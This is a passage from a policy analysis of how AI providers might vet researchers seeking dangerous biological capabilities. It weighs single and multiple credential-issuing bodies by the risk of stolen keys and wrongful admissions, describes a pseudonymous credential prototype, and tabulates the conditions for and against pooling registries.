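| Common standards with separate records | Written rules, and perhaps a list of banned users | Lax rules; thefts and forgeries, which affect only one provider | Small firms still have to protect records and keys themselves |

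How well several vetting bodies work as a compromise depends heavily on who accepts their credentials. Suppose the same ten-unit budget is split equally among the bodies, and someone attacks each one independently.

| Number of bodies | Chance that an attack on a given body succeeds | Chance that at least one falls | Chance that all fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 16% | 0.7% |
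| 3 | 11.5% | 31% | 0.15% |
| 10 | 25% | 94% | About one in a million |

If each of three bodies serves its own group, a given provider faces an 11.5% risk of forged credentials, and a total failure is very unlikely. If every provider accepts credentials from all three, weakest-link protection returns, because an attacker who gets any one body's key can get in everywhere. He has a 31% chance of getting one, about seven times the risk with a single body, even though the providers pay for three.

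The Air Force workshop found the same problem among computers. Schneider reports that when machines trust one another, diversity helps an attacker, because he can choose whichever machine has a flaw he knows how to exploit and use it to reach the rest. Wrongful admission works the same way. If three bodies each wrongly admit 5% of malicious applicants and their errors are independent, an impostor who tries all three has a 14% chance of getting a credential. His chances are better if he knows that one of them is lenient. A shared list of refused applicants would help against repeat attempts, but not against a stolen key.

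The most dangerous capabilities could require credentials from two bodies, so that compromising one wouldn't be enough. With five units of money each, the chance of losing both keys is 0.7%, compared with 4.5% for a single body with all ten units. If the reviewers' errors are independent, wrongful admissions fall from 5% to 0.25%. But if each body wrongly refuses 10% of honest researchers, the two together refuse 19%, and everyone has to go through two reviews. That might be acceptable for a few high-risk tools but would be very annoying for ordinary virology. The two bodies should also use different software and staff, or a single flaw or bribe could defeat both.

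A provider can also keep its own veto. *Know Your Researcher Bio* (Chew, 2026) describes a hackathon prototype in which one issuer reviews a researcher and keeps her file. Providers see only a pseudonym, her approved uses, an expiry date and a few similar details. They check that the credential has a valid signature from an issuer they trust, that it hasn't been revoked, and that the person presenting it is its real holder. Then they apply their own rules to allow the request, deny it or send it to a human reviewer.

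The prototype passed all 22 tests of this checking process, but the cases were synthetic, and Chew says the results are not real-world validation. Some of the prototype's security is a placeholder for what a working service would need.

This design keeps researchers' documents away from the providers, but one issuer still holds all the files and the signing key. A credential forged with that key would pass the cryptographic checks, so the veto would help only if a provider's own rules flagged something odd, such as fifty new researchers from an unfamiliar institute. The prototype also refuses access when its revocation list is out of date or unreachable. This stops people from using revoked credentials during an outage, but an attacker could lock out every honest researcher by keeping the list offline.

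Another option is to divide decisions by risk. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* proposes an independent national board to write rules for hazardous biological data. Scientists would classify their own data first, and institutional or regional committees would check their decisions. The board itself would review only a more worrying subset. It would also guarantee decisions within a set time and let researchers appeal to an independent body. Although the proposal covers data, AI providers could vet people in a similar way. They could vet most researchers themselves under common rules and send only applicants for the riskiest capabilities to a central body. That body's registry would be smaller, but it would contain the people of most interest to a spy.

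Common standards are the least drastic choice and could be enough where providers are already well protected, but they can still leave some shared failures. Schneider's report points out that a successful standard is a kind of monoculture, since attackers have good reason to look for flaws in something everybody uses. If ten providers adopted the same badly designed credential format, the same attack could work against all ten even if each had its own key.

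### Conditions for and against pooling

The figures in this table come from the ten-provider example, so they are more useful for identifying which conditions matter than for estimating the real break-even points.

| Condition | Favors pooling | Opposes pooling |
|---|---|---|
| What an attacker needs | Any one of several similar models | Several tools that do different jobs |
| Reviewers' errors | Different providers make different mistakes | All providers would make the same mistakes |
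| Membership | The laxest providers join | They stay out, or an open model is just as useful |
| Existing security | Most providers can't afford the basics | Most providers already protect records better than the body would |
| Strong attackers | They would attack separate providers anyway | They come only because of the central body |
| Frequency of attacks | Less than 5.5 times that for each provider | More than 5.5 times |
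| Harm from stolen records | Roughly proportional to the number stolen (γ below 1.74) | Much greater for a complete set (γ above 1.74) |
| Main aim | Lowering the average loss | Avoiding the loss of everything at once |
| Old registries | Providers delete them promptly | Copies remain at every provider |
| Funding | Members must keep paying | Members can cut their contributions |
| Issuing power | Someone else can stop a false approval | One signature opens every model |
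| Several bodies | Each serves its own providers, or two must agree | Every provider accepts every body's credentials |
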